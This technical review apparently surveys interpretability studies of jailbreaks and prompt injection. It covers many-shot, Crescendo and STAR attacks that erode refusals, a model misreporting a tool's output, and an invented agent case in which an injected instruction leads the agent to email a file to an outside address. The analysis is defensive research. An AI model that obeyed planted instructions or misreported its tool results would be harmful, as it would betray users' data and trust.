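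This is good evidence that the context changes how the model represents an identical request. But the plots only compare prompts with different numbers of harmful examples, so they can't separate the effect of the examples' content from the effect of prompt length. Separating the two would require a comparison with filler or harmless dialogues of the same length.

Chen and colleagues interpret the shift as temporary fine-tuning, in which each example acts like a small training step on harmful data. In their account, N examples shift the activation Z of the request x by about

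ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σ_i ∇Z(x) · ∇L_i,

where η is a step size, L_i is the model's training loss on example i, and the gradients are with respect to the model's weights. They call this a proof. But the derivation starts by defining the activation after reading the examples as the activation after such a training step, so it assumes the equivalence it is meant to establish. The formula also takes an average. If the examples have similar gradients and η is constant, 16 examples would cause the same shift as one, which contradicts the plots.

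Their defence adds one harmful request with a refusal after the attacker's final request. On Llama, this cut the many-shot success rate from 63.5% to 4.2%. The same text reduced it only to 58.0% at the start of the context and to 42.5% in the middle. Chen and colleagues explain that the added text pulls the activation of the attacker's request back towards refusal. This explanation has a similar problem, because in these models later text can't change activations at earlier positions. The added refusal must instead act on the positions after it, perhaps because the model continues the most recent pattern. A graph of the first reply token could test this by showing whether the refusal features get their input from the added example or from the attacker's request.

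Earlier research cited in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) links the influence of false or harmful examples to late layers and to "false induction heads", attention heads that copy misleading context. This is compatible with a gradual shift in activations, which such heads could cause. The 2026 study itself mixes harmless and harmful examples of compliance in one prompt. Graphs of these prompts could help separate a general tendency to comply from the effect of harmful content.

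### How a model represents a Crescendo reply

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) used probes to study Crescendo on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also tested a version with circuit breakers, a form of fine-tuning that pushes the model's activations on harmful text away from their original direction so that it can't continue writing. Earlier work had found that this defence cut the success of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks of up to ten turns still succeeded 54.2% of the time on the model with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% on the ordinary model.

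The probes learned from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges. They read the last layer of the ordinary model and layer 20 of the hardened one, and classified held-out tokens with 99.7% and 99.9% accuracy, respectively. The researchers split the data by token, so tokens from the same reply could land in both the training and test sets, and accuracy on new replies may be lower.

They then took five successful attacks that they had carried out by hand, kept each final harmful reply fixed, and varied only how much of the conversation came before it. The probes usually classified far more of the reply's tokens as harmful when the context held just the last user message than when it included one more exchange. The share tended to keep falling as they added turns. With the full conversation, the activations in both models were closer to those of harmless replies.

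Keeping the reply fixed is a strong design because a change in the probe's output can't come from different wording in the reply. But the context also gets longer with every turn, and the tests include no harmless conversation of equal length. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that the probes might detect some other difference between Crescendo and the single-turn training data.

Their further tests narrow down which parts of the conversation matter:

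- Putting the whole conversation into a single user message gave nearly identical results, so the markers that separate the speakers hardly matter.
- Blocking attention to the model's earlier replies made the final reply look more harmful in some attacks, but had little effect in others.
- Replacing the conversation with a direct harmful request consistently made the same reply look much more harmful.

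The small effects in the second test don't rule out a role for the earlier replies. If the block applied only to attention from the final reply, information from the earlier replies could still have reached that reply through the user messages in between.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that Crescendo works because no single message contains enough explicit harm to move the model out of a harmless region. But their probes read tokens that come after the model has started to comply. To test this explanation, a graph would have to start from the first token of the reply and show whether the earlier turns suppress features for harm or the final message never activates them.

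### A drop that comes mostly at the first turn

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different Li from the one who studied attribution graphs) measured refusal more directly in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. Their method, STAR, rewrites a harmful request in milder terms, gives the model a professional role, and continues for up to seven turns. When the model refuses, STAR replaces the refusal in the conversation history with a harmless reply. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, STAR succeeded on 89.0% of 50 HarmBench requests.

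They projected the model's activations onto a "refusal direction", which earlier researchers had found by comparing activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Suppressing this direction stops a model from refusing. The last-layer values were:

| Input | Projection onto refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | 2.35 |
| STAR, turn 1 | 0.13 |
| STAR, turn 2 | 0.08 |
| STAR, turn 3 | −0.0081 |

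The values Li and colleagues report fall at every step, but 94% of the decline happens at the first turn. They describe a steady drift away from refusal, though an abrupt shift followed by small changes is a better description. They also report sudden shifts in the model's activations when the assigned role introduces named people or organisations.

The first turn differs from the direct request in wording and role, so we can't tell from these numbers how much of the drop comes from conversation. On a second benchmark, removing the conversation history lowered STAR's success rate by 25.5 points, more than removing any other component did. If the rate fell from the 94% reported for this model on that benchmark, the attack would still succeed about two thirds of the time without the history.

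Their best evidence that history matters comes from changing earlier turns while keeping the final request fixed. Shuffling or shortening the conversation reduced compliance, as did inserting a refusal, especially a late one. Keeping the last two turns worked less well for the attacker than keeping only the last one, so a turn's effect depends on the turns around it.

These ablations show that order and accumulation matter, but not how earlier turns lower the refusal signal. Attribution graphs could trace a refusal feature's inputs in the original conversation and in a shuffled version that the model refuses. Because both versions contain the same text, subject matter would account for far fewer of the differences than in most comparisons of an attack with a refused request.

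A low refusal signal alone is also an unreliable sign of an attack. Li and colleagues note that harmless technical discussions and creative writing produce low values too. They propose looking for a refusal signal that falls while the assigned role's influence grows. This combination would need testing on ordinary role-play, where the role is expected to have a strong influence.

### Measuring an injection's influence

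In a prompt injection attack, the investigator wants to know whether the model's next action came from the planted text. A probe could detect that a tool result contains an instruction, but the model may represent an instruction and still ignore it. To predict compliance, researchers would need to train the probe on similarly worded injections, some that the model followed and some that it ignored.

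Accuracy on short text can also be misleading. Suppose a probe wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000, and its errors are independent. If a single flagged token triggers the alarm, a harmless transcript of 10,000 tokens would trigger it 63% of the time. For agents, the useful figure is accuracy per transcript at realistic lengths.

Attention maps need a similar adjustment for length. If a head spread its attention evenly over 10,000 tokens, a 20-token injection would get 0.2% of the weight. A head that gives the injection 5% is giving it 25 times that share, even though most of its attention goes elsewhere. Comparing this with the attention given to harmless text in the same position would show how much of the excess depends on the instruction.

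The Qwen model edits described at the start come closer to explaining behaviour than a probe or attention map does, because the researchers changed activations and measured whether the injection still succeeded.

*Tokengeist* (2026) applies attribution to whole agent conversations. It scores how strongly each earlier token influenced a chosen part of the model's output, then gives each turn the score of its most influential sentence. This works well for an injection, because averaging over the turn would dilute the injection's score. It works less well for a many-shot prompt, because a message with 256 influential examples may score no higher than a message with one.

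This method has to treat tool results separately. An external program writes them, so the model has no attention weights from generating them. When investigating an injection, the tool result is a natural place to stop tracing back, because the attacker's text enters there. The turn's score would identify the source, but it would take a graph to show whether the model represented the text as a user's request or as an instruction from someone else.

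### Harmless-looking replies and an active jailbreak feature

The Crescendo probe results seem to conflict with the 14-turn graph, but the studies differ in several ways that could explain this. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) reports an active feature for jailbreak prompts in a conversation where the model had moved from refusal to compliance. In the Crescendo probe results, the model's activations on a jailbroken reply look harmless.

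| | Crescendo probes | 14-turn graph |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with and without circuit breakers | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Attack | five successful Crescendo attacks | one real chat that ended in repetitive text |
| Text measured | tokens of the final harmful reply | averages over whole turns |
| Layer | last layer, or layer 20 in the hardened model | layer 16, about 60% of the way through |
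| Measure | similarity to harmful or harmless training replies | one feature's activation and its edges |
| Selection | same test on all five attacks | chain of features chosen by hand |

The type of attack is probably the most important difference. The feature's description refers to attempts to override the model's rules, whereas Crescendo avoids challenging them openly. A model could easily detect an open attempt but miss a gradual one.

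The probes estimate whether a reply resembles harmful text, whereas the feature seems to represent what a user is trying to do. Both results could hold in the same conversation if the model represented the user's message as a jailbreak attempt and its own reply as harmless. The feature's description could also be wrong, as it was for a feature that responded to invented facts.

Testing both measures on one model would settle most of this. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct is a good choice because Der and colleagues have already trained SAEs on it. The test would need successful Crescendo attacks, successful open attempts to override the rules, and harmless conversations matched for topic and length. Researchers would train probes at several layers on single-turn exchanges, then record the probes' outputs and the jailbreak feature's activation on the same user messages and replies.

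| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| The feature is active for open override attempts but not for Crescendo | type of attack |
| In Crescendo, the feature is active on user messages while the probes classify the replies as harmless | text and property measured |
| The probes classify the same replies as harmful at layer 16 but harmless at the last layer | layer |
| The probes classify Crescendo replies as harmful at every layer in Qwen | model |
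| The feature is equally active in harmless conversations | misleading description |

More than one of these could be true. If the feature is active during successful attacks, researchers would still need to strengthen or suppress it and see whether refusals change. They could then build a graph from the first compliant token, add the inactive refusal features by hand, and check whether the jailbreak feature has no edge to those features or whether other parts of the conversation cancel its effect.

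## Tracing selected steps of a long agent transcript

Reruns can show that a tool result led to an agent's action, but not which features carried the effect. A full graph might, but at 235 feature nodes per token, a 40,000-token transcript would have 9.4 million nodes, and the graph's dense matrix would need about 353 TB. Building graphs for only a few important outputs, such as the first token of an unauthorised tool call, uses fewer resources.

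Researchers have built such graphs for reasoning steps, lines of code and single sentences. The graphs seem to contain information about errors, but the tasks are sums, logic puzzles, exam questions and short programs, and none of the studies tests an attack.

### Graphs for single steps, lines and sentences

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) builds one graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and uses it to predict whether the step is correct. *CodeCircuit* (He and colleagues, February 2026) does the same for each line of generated code. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) uses graphs of single sentences to detect unfaithful reasoning, which doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

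| Study | Unit | What they trace | Model | Result | Strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | reasoning step | last token of every step | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | AUROC 92.5 (arithmetic), 75.9 (Boolean logic), 70.2 (word problems) | 76.5, 58.8, 62.6 |
| He and colleagues | line of code | every line | Gemma-2-2B-IT | AUROC 79.9 (Python), 72.2 (C++), 68.1 (Java) | 51.4, 59.1, 57.5 |
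| Shen and colleagues | sentence | a few tokens chosen by uncertainty and effect | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | accuracy 69.0% to 78.0% on four datasets | 57.5% to 73.7% |

AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

In the first two studies, software reduces each graph to statistics, such as the number of active features, their average activation and the density of edges. A classifier then learns which values go with errors, so nobody has to read the graphs. When Zhao and colleagues left out the statistics about the graph's shape, the arithmetic score fell only from 92.5 to 90.9. Much of the signal may therefore come from the features and the output probabilities rather than the paths an investigator would want to follow.

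Some of this result may also come from text length. Their transcoders keep up to 128 active features per layer on each token, so the total number of active features roughly measures length. They also discard everything after the first error, so a wrong step is always the last one in its chain. None of their ten baselines uses only length or step number. This concern is stronger for *CodeCircuit*, where the language model that labelled the code had to mark every line after the first departure from the task as wrong. Its AUROC on Python rose from about 80 to nearly 92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines, and line position could explain part of that rise.

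Even the best score would produce many false alarms. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, and a threshold that caught 95% of them also flagged 37% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps, an investigator would get about 3,800 flags, of which 114 would be real errors. The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57.0 on word problems, below the simple baseline's 62.6. A classifier trained on one kind of attack might likewise fail on another.

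Both studies tested features by switching them off. In one arithmetic problem, the model multiplied too early, and setting a single "multiplication" feature to zero corrected its answer. In a search program, switching off a feature that He and colleagues associate with "greedy matching" corrected a faulty line. These examples show that graphs can help identify features worth testing, but they are individual cases, and Zhao and colleagues describe theirs as a proof of concept.

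### Choosing tokens before tracing

Shen and colleagues reduce the cost by selecting tokens first. They discard the tokens about which the model was most certain. They replace each remaining token with an alternative, let the model finish the sentence again, and measure how much the sentence's meaning and the model's later predictions change. Each token then gets the score

I = N(1 + βH),

where N is the effect of the replacement, H is the model's uncertainty at that token, and β sets how much uncertainty counts. N and H are both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The method keeps the highest-scoring tokens, traces back from the last of them, and allows only features on the selected tokens as sources.

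Both parts of the score seem to help. Accuracy averaged 75.5% across the four datasets with the full score, 69.0% with the effect alone and 65.5% with uncertainty alone. Selection used about half the peak memory of Zhao and colleagues' method and traced about a third as many tokens. The older method ran out of memory on two of the datasets, even on an 80 GB GPU.

If memory grows with the square of the text's length, halving memory use allows an agent transcript to be only 1.4 times as long. The selection rule is also poorly suited to studying an injection, because it selects tokens only from the sentence under study. Shen and colleagues define the trace's context as the question and that sentence, so a planted instruction thousands of tokens earlier would be neither a source nor part of the input.

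The replacement test is still useful for finding a target. If changing one word in an agent's plan changes what the agent does next, that word is a good candidate for a graph.

### Before or after the decision

A graph at one token explains the model's prediction of the next token. Zhao and colleagues use the last token of a step, so their graph explains what the model writes after the step is complete. They also tried the last token of the previous step, where the graph explains how the new step begins.

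The earlier position gave lower AUROC scores than the later one for arithmetic (86.0 instead of 92.5) and Boolean logic (68.7 instead of 75.9), but about the same score for word problems. Zhao and colleagues call the advantage of the later position clear and consistent, although it does better in only five of the nine comparisons across their three measures.

A graph from the later position can include features that represent the error the model has just made. These features help with detection, but they may be a consequence of the error rather than its cause. An investigator who wants to know why an agent sent an email should trace the token that starts the action, using the model's state just before that token.

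The first visibly harmful step may also come too late in the transcript to show where the agent went wrong. Zhao and colleagues dropped the steps after an error because a later step can be correct given a wrong premise. Similarly, when an agent calls an email tool, that may be a sensible way to carry out a plan that had already gone wrong.

### A developer's graph of a tool call

Developers have published few examples of attribution graphs on agent transcripts. The clearest is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Automated audits had found that the model sometimes misreported surprising tool outputs. In one test, the correct answer was 491 and a tool returned 492, but the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. Features for bugs and deception were active, so Anthropic wanted to know whether the model was deliberately misleading the user.

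The graph showed two opposing influences on the answer. An "ends in 92" feature on the tool result promoted the wrong number. An "ends in 91" feature had the stronger effect. It was already active in the user's turn, because the model had worked out the answer while reading the problem, before it called the tool. Anthropic concludes that the model inserted 491 because it attended to its earlier computation, not because it intended to deceive.

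This is close to what someone investigating a prompt injection needs, since the graph separates the influence of a tool result from that of the user's turn. But the card shows only a schematic of the graph, gives no transcript length and reports no intervention on either source. One could test the graph by suppressing the "ends in 91" feature in the user's turn and checking whether the model then reports 492.

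The choice of target also limits the conclusion. The graph shows where the number 491 came from, but not why the model misleadingly claimed that the tool had returned it. The model could have given 491 as its own answer and said that the tool had returned a different one. To explain why it didn't, Anthropic would also have to trace the words that attribute the number to the tool.

After the model wrote the number, features for deception and false information became active. An activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, also described the reply as deceptive. Anthropic infers that the model recognised the discrepancy afterwards. The model's representations after an output may be weak evidence of what caused it, as with the later position in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

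Later work on riskier behaviour gives less detail about graphs. In June 2026, Anthropic reported interpretability analyses indicating that Claude Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. This finding concerns what the model represented during the actions, whereas researchers would use an attribution graph to try to show what led to them.

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed incidents in which it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, while a misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a secondary account, lists the methods as resampling the transcripts, testing the model out of context and analysing its activations. None of these requires an attribution graph, though the list doesn't rule one out. Resampling, which restarts the model many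 times from a chosen point to see how often it does the same thing, is a good way to choose where to build a graph.

### A worked transcript: finding the target

The following case and all its results are invented. A user asks an agent to summarise a company's supplier contracts. The transcript has 40,000 tokens, including twelve tool results of 2,000 tokens each. The fifth result contains a 30-token instruction to send a file to an outside address. Around token 31,000, the agent writes a to-do list with a sentence about sending the file. Near the end, it calls the email tool.

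The unauthorised action begins with the first token of the tool's name, so the investigator starts there. Before building a graph, they restart the agent 100 times from each of four points in the transcript, using simulated tools.

| Restart point | Runs that send the file |
|---|---|
| before the fifth tool result | 0 |
| after the fifth tool result | 40 |
| after the to-do sentence | 92 |
| just before the tool's name | 97 |

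The outcome is almost settled by the time the agent names the tool. The largest increase comes with the to-do sentence, so the investigator adds a second target: the first word in that sentence that commits the agent to sending the file. This choice can be wrong if the counts are noisy, since a rate of 40% over 100 runs is uncertain by about 10 points either way. It can also be wrong because simulated tools may not behave like the real ones.

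For the tool name, the investigator can trace the difference between the logit for the email tool and the logit for the tool the agent should have called. Since the frozen model is linear, each edge to this difference is the edge to the email logit minus the edge to the other logit. Features that promote any tool call mostly cancel, which leaves those that promote the email tool in particular. If the agent would never have chosen the alternative, the graph won't show why it chose email over the tools it might have called.

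### A clean twin and a search for the span

The investigator doesn't yet know which text is responsible, so they make a clean copy of the transcript by replacing all twelve tool results with harmless versions of the same length and layout. Unlike a paired short prompt, this transcript also contains sentences that the agent wrote because of the attack, so the investigator has to vary those separately.

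| Tool results | To-do sentence | Probability of email tool |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | 97% |
| clean | original | 88% |
| original | replaced | 20% |
| clean | replaced | 1% |

The tool results had already had most of their effect by causing the to-do sentence. The committing word in that sentence has a probability of 50% with the original results and below 1% with the clean ones. Comparing only the first two rows would suggest that the tool results hardly mattered.

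As with other paired conversations, the harmless documents may also differ from the originals in subject or style, and the agent's later text may not fit them.

To find the responsible result, the investigator replaces the results one at a time and measures the probability of the committing word. This takes twelve forward passes, and only replacing the fifth result changes the probability much. Six more passes, each halving the suspect text, narrow that result's 2,000 tokens to about 31. A cut through the middle of the instruction could disable both halves, so the investigator should repeat the last few steps with overlapping windows.

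If two tool results contain the same instruction, replacing only one of them may not change the agent's action. The investigator can instead start from the clean twin and restore one original result at a time. Any result that can cause the action on its own should then do so. This would miss an instruction split between two documents, because neither half works alone. In that case, the investigator can start from the original transcript and replace one result at a time, since replacing either half should prevent the action.

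### Tracing the chosen parts

The investigator now builds a graph for the committing word. Nothing after token 31,000 can affect it, so choosing this earlier target leaves 9,000 fewer tokens to analyze. They keep token-level features for the 200 tokens before the target and for 100 tokens around the planted instruction. These 300 tokens have about 70,500 active features. They divide everything else into 40 groups, one for each turn or tool result.

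With a cap of 7,500 traced nodes, the edges take about 2 GB, compared with roughly 212 TB for the full graph up to that word. In a model with 16 layers of 32 heads, the full attention patterns would take about 980 GB at 2 bytes per weight, but the rows for the 300 token-level positions take only about 10 GB. To store only those rows, the software has to treat the activations of all the grouped tokens as fixed inputs.

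Opposing effects within a group can cancel, so the investigator checks both the sum of the effects and the sum of their absolute values. They then split any group where either sum is large and trace again. Adaptive construction is similar in that it explores the most influential nodes first.

The transcoder is another source of error. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on general text and found that further training on chat data changed the score only slightly, from 92.5 to 91.4 on arithmetic and from 70.2 to 72.0 on word problems. That is mildly reassuring for someone using a public transcoder, but their tasks didn't involve refusals or tool output, where a transcoder trained on web text is more likely to lack the right features.

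Suppose the graph links an "instruction" feature on the planted text to a "task to do" feature just before the committing word. The investigator should suppress the first feature, let the attention patterns change, and restart the agent after the fifth tool result. If the number of runs that send the file drops from 40 to near zero, and suppressing random features of similar strength has little effect, the link is probably real. The investigator should also check features that are active in the clean twin but missing from the attack, because the agent may have failed to treat the text as data.

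### Leaving out early context

Deleting the early part of the transcript and tracing the rest can change the behaviour that needs explaining. The early part contains the system prompt and the user's request, which compete with the planted instruction for the model's attention. Without them, the agent might follow the planted instruction simply because no other task remains. A graph of the shortened transcript could be accurate and still mislead readers about why the agent acted as it did in the original.

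The investigator should at least check that the target's probability stays the same after the transcript is cut. This check is not sufficient, because different mechanisms can produce the same probability. Repeating the removal tests on the shortened transcript would help. If replacing the planted instruction lowers the probability by 50 percentage points in the original but by 10 in the shortened version, the cut has changed how the model reaches its decision.

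Running the full transcript and treating the early activations as fixed preserves the behaviour exactly. However, the graph then credits the fixed activations with everything that flows through them, whatever caused them. In the worked case, suppose the committing word receives 10 units of input:

- 3 from the user's request;
- 2 directly from the planted instruction;
- 5 from the agent's turn just after it read the fifth tool result.

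If 4 of those last 5 units came from the planted instruction, its full contribution is 6 units. A graph that treats the agent's turn as fixed shows only 2, so the agent's turn looks like the main cause. To correct this, the investigator has to include that turn in the token-level part and trace further back.

Stopping a trace at the activations on a tool result has a similar problem, because only the result's tokens are outside input. By the later layers, the activations on those tokens also reflect what the model read earlier, such as the user's request. A trace that stops there can show that the decision depended on these activations, but not how much of that influence came from the tool result's text.

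### Decisions spread over several tokens

A single graph also doesn't explain why the agent wrote its earlier text. In a graph of the tool name, the words of the to-do sentence are input tokens with no incoming edges, so the investigator needed a second graph to trace why the agent wrote them. A long transcript may require several such links between graphs, and each one can be wrong.

Chance also affects each link, because the model usually samples its words. In the worked case, the committing word had a probability of 50%. The graph can explain why the probability was that high, but not why the word was sampled in this run and not in another.

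Sometimes no single word commits the agent to a decision. If ten sentences each raised the chance of sending the file by 9 points, a graph of any one of them would explain about a tenth of the change. The investigator could instead trace a weighted sum of outputs from all ten sentences, and a single backward pass would give the first set of edges. As with groups of features, opposing effects would cancel, and the sum would hide any differences between the sentences.

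An agent makes several choices even when writing a single email. It may choose the tool's name based on the to-do list, while it copies the address from the planted text. Copying is easy to trace, so a graph of the address would probably show a strong path back to the injection. But any agent that had already decided to send the file would copy the address in much the same way, so that path does little to explain why the agent obeyed.
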